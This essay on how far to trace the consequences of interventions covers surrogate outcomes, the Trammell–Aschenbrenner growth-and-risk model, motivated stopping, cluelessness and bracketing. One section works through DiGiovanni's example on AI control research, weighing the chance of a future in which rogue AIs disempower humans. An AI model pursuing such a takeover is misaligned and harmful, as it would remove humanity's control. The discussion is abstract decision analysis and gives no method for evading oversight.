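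Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise with nine trials in poorer countries that had followed people for 5 to 20 years, including trials of cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. The standard errors averaged about half the size of those from the real long-run results, but the method underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations. Their main explanation is that some early results that mattered were missing. The bias seemed smaller for simpler programmes. It was no smaller when the early results predicted the late one more accurately in the survey data, so a good fit there is little evidence that the bias is small.

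A project in Colombia shows how much long-term predictions depend on which early results are available. It paid students $20 every two months and promised another $300 if they went on to college or university. In an earlier talk about the data, Bernard reported that the payments had a positive effect after 12 years. Predictions based only on secondary school attendance put the effect near zero, while those based only on whether students had entered higher education by the eighth year were much closer to the actual effect. He concluded that the method works well over four or five years but poorly over ten.

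Technology companies face the same problem over shorter periods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, defines a short-run effect as one measured after seven days or over the length of a typical experiment, which varies widely between platforms. It describes a very simple index that multiplies the early effect on some measure by a conversion factor. More careful versions can do well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index built after the first month gave estimates that researchers couldn't distinguish from the real effect on revenue over 18 months. Targeting based only on revenue from the first one to six months did no better than the company's existing policy. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues from experiments at Netflix that running more short tests can be worth the loss of reliability.

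Stopping early can make an intervention look either better or worse than it is. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound, which may be fair for programmes like the ones they studied but would have been disastrous for the heart drugs.

An index is also limited to the kinds of outcomes that someone has already observed. Nobody has data on civilisations that have run their course, so no index can convert this year's results into a fraction of achievable value. An analyst can still use one to predict career outcomes from test scores, which leaves fewer links in the chain to judgement.

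### Following economic growth further

For many large questions, we have no trial to check, and the conclusion can change each time we trace the effects one step further. Suppose a foundation could fund research that speeds up technology across the whole economy. This would make people richer, so anyone who stops at this effect will approve. But it would also bring forward weapons and engineered diseases that could end civilisation, which looks like a reason to slow down.

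Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technological progress will usually fail to make us safer in the long run and may make a catastrophe more likely. In their simple starting model, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If a dangerous stage has a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and lasts 100 years, we have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving it. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 95 per cent. If progress stops during the stage, the risk continues every year until a catastrophe happens. They compare this to sending the world back to 1924 over and over. Each year might be safer than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs every time.

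The argument fails if no later stage is safe enough, because a catastrophe is then certain at any speed. It can also fail if some safeguards don't speed up with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve on a fixed schedule while technology makes the world more dangerous. If the danger grows with the square root of time, their formula gives a 14 per cent chance of surviving for good. If the danger grows slightly faster than linearly with time, the chance is zero.

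To explain why later stages might be safer, the model includes a government that decides how much consumption to give up for safety. In the main example, doubling both technology and consumption doubles the yearly risk, while halving consumption at the same level of technology cuts the risk to a quarter. A society could therefore halve its risk by doubling its technology and keeping its consumption constant.

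At first the government gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. The yearly risk rises, then falls as people get richer and, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, more willing to pay for safety. This happens even if the government discounts the future at 2 per cent a year and so cares little about the distant future. In this model the danger comes from technology, not from consumption as in the version Thorstad criticised.

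The risk falls fast enough for lasting survival only if the value of an extra dollar drops by more than half each time consumption doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a drop of about 65 per cent, in line with standard estimates. If the value drops by half or less, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even with the policy the government considers best.

They set today's risk at 0.1 per cent a year and choose figures that make it begin to fall in about 25 years. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for good is then about 65 per cent. A sudden leap of ten years in technology would remove ten years of exposure to risk and multiply this chance by about 1.011:

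0.65 × 0.011 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

This figure already accounts for the risk of a later catastrophe, because the model adds up the risk in every future year. But few donors can bring all technology forward by ten years. On the same figures, a grant that brought it forward by one day would add about 0.0002 percentage points.

The weakest assumption is that governments choose well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas imply that, in the long run, the share of possible consumption people enjoy halves about every 58 years, with the rest going to safety, although consumption still grows by 0.8 per cent a year. It's hard to imagine voters accepting this. They cite an estimate that deliberate spending on existential safety was only $100 million in 2020, though they think it leaves out a great deal, including the cost of regulation. They accept that bad enough policy could reverse their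 result.

Their result is also less clear if the danger comes from inventing things rather than from having them. If each invention has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, faster progress brings the same dangers sooner without changing the total risk, while stopping for good would avoid the later ones. If inventing several things at once makes each more dangerous, faster progress can increase the total risk. In the newer version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe a growth rate that minimizes total risk. They say this rate is usually above zero and could easily be high. Growing faster than that would mean giving up some safety.

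*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, an EA Forum critique of an earlier version, calls that version's conclusions "not very robust", mainly because it uses one simple equation to represent everything that affects the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to a model by the economist Charles Jones in which growth does no harm but takes inventors' time away from safety. A foundation that accepted Jones's model would fund safety research even if it thought growth was good.

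Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a strong case against stopping all progress permanently. Their argument is much less useful for deciding whether to slow down one dangerous technology, because their main result applies only when everything speeds up or slows down together. They acknowledge that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases might reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace of progress.

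### Considerations that reverse the verdict

Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls arguments like these crucial considerations, meaning ones that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took them into account. An argument that a charity's work does more harm than good would count, but a new estimate that the charity is 10 per cent more effective than we thought would not.

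Bostrom gives the example of a tiny improvement to an address field, which seems obviously good because it saves everyone a little time at almost no cost. But he thinks its main effect, apart from a very small boost to growth, might be to bring advanced AI slightly closer, which might make the world worse in expectation.

Bostrom calls a series of these considerations a "deliberation ladder", where each step may contradict the last. Economic growth looks good because it makes people richer, then bad because it brings danger sooner. It looks good again because it may also shorten the dangerous period, but that conclusion is uncertain if governments might not spend enough on safety.

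Someone who has already changed their mind twice should expect that they might change it again. Suppose each further step has a 40 per cent chance of reversing the verdict. With one step left, the current verdict has a 60 per cent chance of being final. With two steps left, the chance is 52 per cent, since two reversals would cancel out, and with three it is just over 50 per cent.

Not every decision needs endless analysis, because the later steps often affect all the options alike or are too small to change which is best. An analyst can reasonably stop after looking for a step that could reverse the verdict, as the inspectorate did in the treaty example, and finding none that is likely enough and large enough.

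### Why people stop where they do

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton asked why actions so often have unexpected consequences. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists the causes he gave, including ignorance, error and the "imperious immediacy" of interests. By the last he meant that people can want the first result of an action so badly that they don't consider what will follow. A doctor who sees a dangerous rhythm on a patient's heart trace, for example, naturally wants it to stop. Merton thought basic values could have the same effect, because someone who feels bound to act may not ask what the action will lead to.

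People may also stop because they like the answer they have reached. Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* that in real life we have to gather our own evidence and decide when we have enough. Someone buying a house, for example, has to decide when to stop viewing houses and choose one. Motivated stopping means ending the search because the evidence so far favours the conclusion we want, while motivated continuation means carrying on because the evidence doesn't yet favour that conclusion.

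Analysts who report only true effects can still reach badly biased conclusions if they choose when to stop tracing based on the results so far. Suppose an intervention has nine independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. An analyst who adds up all nine will approve half of such interventions. An analyst who wants to approve them, and stops as soon as the running total is above zero, will approve about 75 per cent. An analyst who wants to reject them, and stops as soon as the total is below zero, will reject about 75 per cent. Both can truthfully say that they kept looking whenever the evidence was against the conclusion they wanted.

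Motivated continuation is harder to criticise because asking for more evidence sounds careful. But gathering it takes time and money, and a decision delayed for it may come too late to help anyone. Someone who has seen good evidence against a favourite project should at least lower their opinion of it while they look for more.

A longer causal chain gives an advocate more places to stop tracing. They can stop at the direct effect if it looks good, or continue to the far future if it doesn't. Gregory Lewis warns about one result of this in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. He imagines Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver answers that giving to the opera is best for that too. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the same donation were best for both, and it is more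 likely that Oliver loves opera and looked for reasons to support it.

The same suspicion applies when someone chooses a charity for its benefits today and then finds that it is also the best one for the next million years. If 1,000 charities had unrelated rankings for near-term and long-term good, the chance that the same charity topped both would be one in 1,000. The rankings are probably related, because a well-run charity tends to do better on both, but a charity can easily be good on both without being the best on both.

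Convergence can be real when one cause explains both results. If the far future will be much better if the people who shape it care about animals, a campaign that changes attitudes to farm animals might do a lot of good now and later. Its supporters would still have to show that the charity that spares the most animals today also changes attitudes the most. A charity could spare more animals by getting farms to change their cages without customers noticing.

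Some readers of *Existential Risk and Growth* may have found it convenient in the same way. In *Strategy* (2026), published in the business newsletter 2PM, Web Smith writes that the paper gave "a rigorous backbone" to an intuition from online retail, brand-building and defence that the way to survive danger is to go faster. Smith concludes that civilisation should steer but not brake. Yet according to a passage Smith quotes from the paper, faster growth can increase the risk from new inventions. The intuition's success in retail is hardly evidence that it applies to the survival of civilisation, though it could still be right.

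### Signs of a chain cut short or stretched

If the last event in a chain is something nobody wants for its own sake, such as a steadier heart trace, a higher test score or more time spent in an app, the author has probably stopped tracing too early. Stopping there may be justified if someone has shown, in similar cases and for the same kind of intervention, that changes in it led to the outcome people care about and weren't just correlated with it.

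It also helps to ask when the author chose the stopping point. The organisers of the large heart trial named death or cardiac arrest from irregular heartbeats as its main outcome. The lorcainide researchers never clearly specified the main time for comparing irregular heartbeats, and they made 48 secondary comparisons, which gave them many possible stopping points. Readers should also check who is missing from the final figures, because patients who died, students who dropped out and customers who left may be the people the intervention harmed.

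A commenter on the discussion thread *How do you identify motivated cognition in other people?* treats opposition to quick, easy tests as strong evidence of motivated stopping. They also treat enthusiasm only for tests that nobody can yet carry out as moderate evidence of motivated continuation. By this standard, asking for new trials of flecainide in patients unlike those who died is not suspicious, because researchers could run them.

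The most important link in a stretched chain is often added late, after a simpler argument has failed, and it usually has the least evidence. The applicant who wanted AI safety money for a paper on driverless cars appealed to "friendliness between nations" only because the paper did nothing for AI safety directly. If removing a link would change the recommendation, that link needs better evidence than any other.

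Another check is to write a chain of the same length that leads to the opposite conclusion. Growth might make countries friendlier, but it might also pay for larger armies and give countries more to fight over. If the opposite chain seems just as believable, the original gives little reason to fund anything without evidence that favors it.

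## Whether the far end of the chain can be known

However carefully an analyst traces each link, the final estimate is meaningless if nobody can tell what the later effects will be. Several philosophers argue that we usually have no justified view on which of two acts has the better total consequences, a condition they call cluelessness.

In 2000 James Lenman used this idea to attack consequentialism, the theory that only consequences make acts right or wrong. An EA Forum post named after his article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, outlines the argument: we have no idea what the long-term effects of our acts will be, so we can't tell which acts consequentialism recommends, and a moral theory that can't guide us isn't adequate. The post replies that consequences could be what matters even if nobody could predict them, which may rescue the theory but doesn't help a foundation choose between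 two grants.

### Effects with no evidence either way

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts part of Lenman's case. She argues that the unpredictable effects of an act need not fade with time, as some people hope they will. A delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and everything that child later does is then an effect of the delay. The number of people whose existence depends on the delay grows with each generation.

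Good and bad effects may not cancel out as fully as some people hope. Suppose an act has many independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Many cancel, but the typical size of the remainder grows with the square root of the number of effects. With 100 effects, the total is about 8 away from zero on average, and with 10,000 it is about 80 away. A foreseeable benefit worth 1 would rarely decide which act turned out better. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will in fact have better consequences than another.

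The counterfactual difference is an expected value, so possible effects can cancel exactly in it even when the actual effects don't. In Greaves's example of helping a stranger across a street, helping could lead to a dictatorship, but so could not helping, and the two possibilities are equally likely and equally bad. Together they add nothing to the difference in expected value, so whether helping is better depends on the foreseeable benefit to the stranger.

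Lenman rejects this move because it relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. If we know nothing about the colour of a book's cover, we could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a probability of one half, or we could list ten colours and give red one tenth.

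Greaves replies that this refutes only a version of the principle that applies to every possible division. Doctors who interpret a medical trial often begin with a "flat" set of probabilities, which is a form of indifference, and few of us would ignore their advice for that reason. Nobody has worked out exactly when the principle holds, but she thinks it clearly holds for precise mirror-image stories. For example, I might cause a hurricane by moving my hand to the left, or equally by keeping it still.

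### Evidence that points both ways

Greaves calls such cases "simple" cluelessness and thinks they are harmless. She worries much more about "complex" cluelessness, where we have some reasons to think one act's unforeseen effects would tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

Greaves's example is giving bed nets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators mainly count the young children whose lives the nets save. But those children will grow up and have children of their own, and lower child mortality also changes how many children other families choose to have. If the population grows as a result, the effect could be good or bad, and it could easily be larger than the benefit to the children saved. Greaves also raises a worry from Emily Clough that governments may provide less health care when foreign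 donors pay for it.

Indifference doesn't help here, because the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few aren't symmetrical. They rest on different evidence about different things, and no plausible principle requires us to give a claim a probability of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The boundary does look unstable. Two opposite stories can seem equally likely until somebody notices a reason to think one is more likely, and then the case is no longer simple.

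### Keeping a range of expected values

Greaves suggests representing complex cluelessness with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In the arms-control example, the foundation thought the treaty would raise the chance of a permanent tyranny by between 0.01 and 0.05, which put the total value of its grant between +0.0006 and −0.0010. If the evidence doesn't favour any particular probability increase in that range, the foundation can keep the whole range and treat the grant's expected value as imprecise.

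A foundation using a set of probabilities then needs a rule for choosing. Under maximality, the most liberal rule Greaves considers, an act is permissible unless some other act is better on every probability in the set. Making the grant and refusing it are then both permissible. Under a stricter rule, an act is permissible only if no other act is better on *any* probability in the set. Neither choice is then permissible, so the rule is little help to a foundation that must make one of them. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that maximality is plausible but hard to reconcile with many of effective altruists' proposed priorities.

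A small improvement doesn't break this kind of deadlock. If the grant were also guaranteed to do 0.0001 of good, its range would run from +0.0007 to −0.0009, and the foundation still couldn't say which option was better. If the two options had been exactly equal, any added good would have made the grant the better one.

Greaves presents all this tentatively. She allows that a sceptic may be right that each of us should settle on a probability and act on it. Complex cluelessness would then be uncomfortable, but it wouldn't stop anyone from calculating an expected value.

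### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who has worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the problem affects every choice we make. He gave his reasons in a series of posts in 2025 and restated them in *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) as an argument with three premises.

**The normative premise** is that we can justify preferring one act to another for impartial reasons only if we have grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves would give the first a higher expected value. Impartial reasons count everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. The idealised version has the same evidence as we do but unlimited power to reason about it. It isn't enough that the act seems good or follows a sensible rule.

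The conceptual premise is that if we understand the possible consequences only roughly, we may have no grounds to expect the idealised reasoner to rank the act above, below or equal to the alternative. Any exact figure would be arbitrary, and so would a "best guess" about which act is better.

**The empirical premise** is that our understanding really is this coarse for any pair of acts. This is partly because some possible outcomes have never occurred to us, and partly because we picture the rest too vaguely to evaluate them. "AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous number of futures, some perhaps wonderful and others horrifying. DiGiovanni calls both problems unawareness.

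If all three premises are true, nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. This applies to buying bed nets as much as to preventing extinction. DiGiovanni thinks honesty, compassion and loyalty to friends can still guide us, because they don't depend on adding up the consequences for the whole universe.

He offers two main reasons for the empirical premise. We can trust an intuitive judgement when we understand the mechanisms involved and have consistently succeeded in similar situations, but neither is true of the far future. We have no experience of superintelligence or of civilisations spread across many stars. People trying to improve the far future have also repeatedly found crucial considerations that reversed their conclusions, which suggests that there are more to find.

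The considerations we have found may also be an unrepresentative sample. People notice possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss. So an analyst who has listed ten good effects and four bad ones can't assume that the missing effects come in the same proportion.

### A worked example from AI safety

The third post in the series, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), applies the argument to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals are bad. DiGiovanni assumes that civilisation will soon enter one of four lasting states and that the research matters only by changing their probabilities. The research's net effect is then the sum of the changes in probability, each multiplied by the value of its state.

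| Lasting state | Change in probability, in percentage points | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue: AIs that have disempowered humans lock in their values and settle space | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent: fairly benevolent humans do so | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent: fairly malevolent humans do so | Whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other: everything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

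The units of value are arbitrary rather than fractions of achievable value, since a benevolent future can score as high as 2. DiGiovanni admits he pulled the numbers "out of thin air", but he argues that we have no reason to choose narrower ranges.

The research might raise the chance of a rogue future, for example by making AI companies complacent or speeding up AI development. It might also change the chance of a great war. How good each future would be is just as uncertain. Humans may be unusually stubborn about philosophy, and if nobody from Earth settles space, aliens might do it better or worse than we would have.

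He then picks six combinations from these ranges. Each cell in the table gives the figures for Rogue, Benevolent, Malevolent and Other, in that order.

| Case | Changes in probability, in percentage points | Values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 2, −0.2, 0 | +0.0058 |
| B | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.2, 0 | −0.0122 |
| C | −0.5, +1, +0.5, −1 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | +0.0005 |
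| D | +0.5, +1, +0.5, −2 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| E | −0.2, +0.2, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| F | −0.2, +0.04, 0, +0.16 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.0003 |

The result for case A, for example, is:

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

Cases A and B differ only in how good a benevolent human future would be. The research's net effect turns negative when that value falls below 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue future. The threshold is this high because the research lowers the probability of the rogue future by two percentage points but raises that of the benevolent future by only one. Most of the remaining point goes to "Other", which is worth nothing in both cases.

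In case C the research makes a rogue future less likely, and in case D more likely. If its effects on the chances of benevolent and malevolent futures are held fixed, it must cut the chance of a rogue future by at least 0.4 percentage points to avoid doing harm. In cases E and F the research cuts the chance of a rogue future by the same amount, but the futures that replace it differ. It does good only if at least 37.5 per cent of the probability taken from rogue futures goes to benevolent ones.

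DiGiovanni rejects averaging the six results because any set of weights would be another arbitrary guess. He concludes that we have no impartial reason either to do the research or to avoid it.

The ranges almost guarantee this result, because they allow the research to make a rogue future either more or less likely. The calculation shows what follows from deep uncertainty, but the arguments about unawareness have to justify assuming uncertainty this deep. DiGiovanni also treats the uncertainties about the four states as independent. If some unknown fact, such as how much happiness digital minds can feel, raises or lowers the value of human-led and AI-led futures together, some of the extreme combinations can't occur. An analyst could then estimate the difference between two futures more precisely than the value of either. Greaves similarly notes that comparing two acts doesn't require knowing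 the expected value of each.

### Objections and replies

The most common reaction is that we have to choose anyway. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, imagines someone with a gun to their head who has to name a precise minute, and says they should pick as well as they can, however little they know. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason to choose one option over the other. That seems right, since someone who has to take one of two sealed boxes may have no reason to think the one they take is better.

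Other critics dispute the normative premise, arguing that simple rules let us compare acts without estimating their total value. David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen have defended this approach. DiGiovanni replies that a rule gives us an impartial reason only if following it tends to produce better consequences overall, so its defenders have to explain why it would. A rule that has worked for vaccines and roads may not work for unprecedented events.

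Some philosophers think certain acts are so obviously better that any argument otherwise must contain a mistake. Most people would say this about saving a child from malaria. DiGiovanni agrees that we have other reasons to save the child, but he denies that we can simply see that the total consequences are better, because nobody's intuitions take account of the next billion years. I think this is his most persuasive reply, though it won't persuade anyone who is more confident that saving the child is better than that all three premises are true.

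Decision theorists have a more technical objection. Suppose someone prefers option A+ to option A but can't compare either with option B. They might swap A+ for B, since they don't prefer A+ to B, and later swap B for A, which leaves them worse off than when they started. DiGiovanni replies that this "money pump" works only if the person has to ignore earlier choices when making each new one. Someone who remembers giving up A+ can refuse the second swap.

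William MacAskill accepts that an act has many effects we can't foresee, but expects the good and bad ones to balance, so we can rely on the effects we can estimate. This is Greaves's answer to simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni thinks it fails for effects we haven't thought of, because we have some evidence about them. If we discovered that campaigning for the welfare of digital minds could help a hostile AI win human sympathy, for example, that should affect what we expect from the possibilities we haven't found, but it isn't clear how much, or even in which direction.

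A commenter, Robi Rahman, welcomed this because a discovery that shows which way our estimates are biased lets us correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that discoveries point in several directions at once, and that not knowing how to combine them is different from knowing that they balance. Each is right about different cases. We could lower our estimates for a type of project if most of its newly discovered effects had turned out to be bad, but when the record is short and mixed, any correction is mostly a guess.

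Richard Ngo points out that we face unawareness in ordinary life too. Nobody can list everything that might follow from taking a new job, but we don't conclude that all jobs are equally good bets. DiGiovanni accepts this and says the cases differ in degree. In his view, our understanding is too coarse when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and he thinks this is true of impartial value but not of most careers.

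It is hard to say exactly where that line falls. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay by Jim Buhler, raises this problem and argues that at least some contrived choices escape the argument. If some do, analysts need a way to recognise which real choices are similar enough to them, and the word "arbitrary" is too imprecise for that.

### Whether guesses about the future beat chance

Gregory Lewis objects that people can forecast difficult geopolitical events better than chance, so our guesses about which acts tend to be better are probably worth something too. Even guesses only slightly better than chance would be enough to choose by.

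DiGiovanni answers that forecasters have shown their skill on near-term questions, where surprises are mostly variations on familiar events. Nobody has checked a guess about the total consequences of an act. He also thinks a slight advantage doesn't decide the matter when we have other evidence we can't weigh, just as a bonus of 0.0001 didn't decide the treaty question.

Evidence over longer periods is mixed. Bernard, Lee and Wang's predictions for development programmes were fairly accurate over 5 to 20 years, but the predictions relied on data about similar people whose later lives were already known. In AI, where the field was changing quickly, most forecasters were wrong over 18 months.

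Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or computers but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and better institutions would help. Two centuries later, those still look like good guesses. DiGiovanni thinks this is weak evidence about the far future, because human biology and ordinary economic forces largely determined how well people lived over those 200 years. The guesses also look worse when we include animals, since stable and prosperous societies went on to build factory farms.

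Even real skill shrinks quickly along a chain. Suppose each of n links either keeps an effect's direction or reverses it, and an analyst judges each link correctly with probability p. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of getting the final direction right is:

1/2 + (2p − 1)^n / 2

An analyst who judges each of five links correctly 90 per cent of the time gets the final direction right 66 per cent of the time. With 70 per cent accuracy at each link, that falls to 50.5 per cent. If the chain then has a sixth link where intuition misleads people and only 40 per cent judge correctly, the 50.5 per cent falls to 49.9 per cent, and the analyst would do very slightly better by reversing every conclusion.

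Lewis could reply that half a percentage point is worth having when the stakes are enormous, which is true if the analyst knows they are not mistaken about any link. Someone who has done well over ten years has evidence about the links that take effect within ten years, but very little about the rest.

Lock-in shortens the chain. If civilisation will enter a permanent state within 20 years, an analyst needs to predict only 20 years of events, and tests over 5 to 20 years become much more relevant. But those tests don't help with the other half of DiGiovanni's model, how good each permanent state would be. The verdicts in Cases A and B are opposite even though the research changes every probability by the same amount in both.

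DiGiovanni suggests comparing fields where people have often discovered considerations that reversed earlier conclusions with fields where they rarely have, to see which forecasting methods hold up best as such discoveries become more common. A method that did well in the fields with the most reversals would deserve more trust about the far future, though still less than on questions researchers could check.

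### Setting aside what we can't judge

Someone who accepts the unawareness argument may still feel that buying bed nets is better than doing nothing. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to justify this feeling. They propose basing a decision on the people whose interests we can judge and "bracketing", or setting aside, the rest.

One example compares a donation for malaria nets with one to a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 to one child, and the wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations get −100 if the world's resources run out and +50 if they don't. With the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30 per cent. The nets might increase the population, so with them the chance could be anything from 30 to 80 per cent.

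- Wish: 1 + (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 50) = 6
- Nets, at 30 per cent: 10 + (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 50) = 15
- Nets, at 80 per cent: 10 + (0.8 × −100) + (0.2 × 50) = −60

The nets are better if the chance that resources run out is below 36 per cent and worse if it is above, so an ordinary consequentialist with this range of probabilities can't rank the two donations. Bracketing sets aside the future generations and compares only the two children, which favours the nets by 10 to 1.

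With bracketing, we choose the nets without claiming that they have a higher expected total value, so we are no longer estimating the counterfactual difference in the value of the whole future. That claim would follow if the effects on future people cancelled out, but bracketing doesn't assume that they do.

We can decide whom to set aside in two ways, and they can disagree. Suppose an act will certainly take 1 unit from Ann, give 10 to one of two strangers and take 5 from the other, but we have no idea which stranger will gain. In "bottom-up" bracketing, we consider each person separately. We can't say whether the act is good for either stranger, so we set both aside and reject the act for Ann's sake. But the act produces a net gain of 4 units whichever stranger benefits. In "top-down" bracketing, we find the largest group whose total we can judge, which here is all three people, and approve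 the act. Kollin and colleagues favour the top-down version for this reason.

Top-down bracketing can produce circular rankings. In one of their cases, act A is better than B by 1 unit for one group, and B is better than C by 1 unit for the same group, but the effects on a second group are unclear in both comparisons. When C is compared with A, the effects on both groups are clear, and C is better by 6 to 8 units in total. The method therefore ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. They respond with a version for sequences of choices that prevents anyone from exploiting the circle to make the chooser give up value for nothing.

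They argue that bracketing favours near-term causes, because we can often judge the effects on people alive today but rarely those on people in the far future. An analyst who adopted bracketing could stop the chain at the last group of people whose total gain or loss was clear.

Bracketing doesn't automatically give the near-term verdict, however. A campaign against eating meat would help farmed animals, but it might leave more land for wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. If we can judge the effect on each group separately but not on both together, we could set aside either group, with opposite results, so bracketing gives no answer. Saving people's lives raises similar questions, since the people saved may eat meat.

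AI also complicates the division between near and far. If AI might kill today's children within a few years, preventing this would help people who still count under bracketing. Supporters of work to reduce AI risk would still have to show that it makes a catastrophe less likely and does more good for those children than nets would. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can show the first, for the reasons behind cases C and D.

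It also matters whether we set aside people or regions of space and time. Our choices affect who will be born, so it may make no sense to ask whether an act is better for a particular future person. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions instead. This makes the calculations easier, but it's hard to see why a region should matter morally apart from whoever lives in it.

### A competition to refute the argument

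In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. PhilEvents' *CFP* (2026) advertised a top prize of $2,500, with up to $50,000 more for a decisive refutation or a genuinely original solution. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the competition drew 76 essays.

Elliott Thornley won with an argument that we should reject some acts even if we accept ranges of probabilities. In an invented example, our evidence leaves open two theories about the future. Act A is worth 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, act B is worth 0 and 10, and act C is worth 4 on both. We can't rank C against A or against B. But if we toss a coin to choose between A and B, the expected value is 5 on both theories, so the coin toss is better than C whichever theory is true. If any real choices are like this, we can sometimes justify an impartial preference.

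Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, admired the argument but doubted that we can identify acts like C in practice. He also thought the argument gives little support to the acts that remain. Continuing to work at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one set of probabilities and terrible on another set that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that maximality is too sensitive to outliers. If a thousand sets of probabilities favour an act and one doesn't, the rule doesn't settle the choice. He proposed measuring *how strongly* the evidence favours an act. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The treaty grant's value ranges from −0.0010 to +0.0006, so its midpoint is −0.0002 and its half-width is 0.0008. Refusing the grant is worth exactly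 zero, so the score is −0.0002 / 0.0008 = −0.25, which counts mildly against the grant.

Clifton's main worry was that the edges of our ranges are too vague for this. The treaty example supports this worry. If the foundation had put the highest plausible increase in the chance of tyranny at 0.03 instead of 0.05, the score would have been +0.5, and the formula would have favoured the grant.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), the other second-place essay, defends the version of bracketing that Kollin and colleagues rejected. Its pseudonymous author argues that our reasons to help come from particular people. In the example above, Ann has a clear complaint against the act and neither stranger has a clear complaint against rejecting it, so her complaint should decide the matter. DiGiovanni said the essay made him more favourable to this version, but he still doubts that anyone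 can use it to decide what to do, because a donation for nets will be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't say how the two compare.

The judges withheld the $50,000 prize, and Aldred and Tremlett report that their minds "have not been significantly changed". This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since the judges were DiGiovanni himself; Clifton, his coauthor on the bracketing paper; and Mogensen, who had already argued that maximality threatens effective altruists' priorities. The large prize remains open, and the panel may change.
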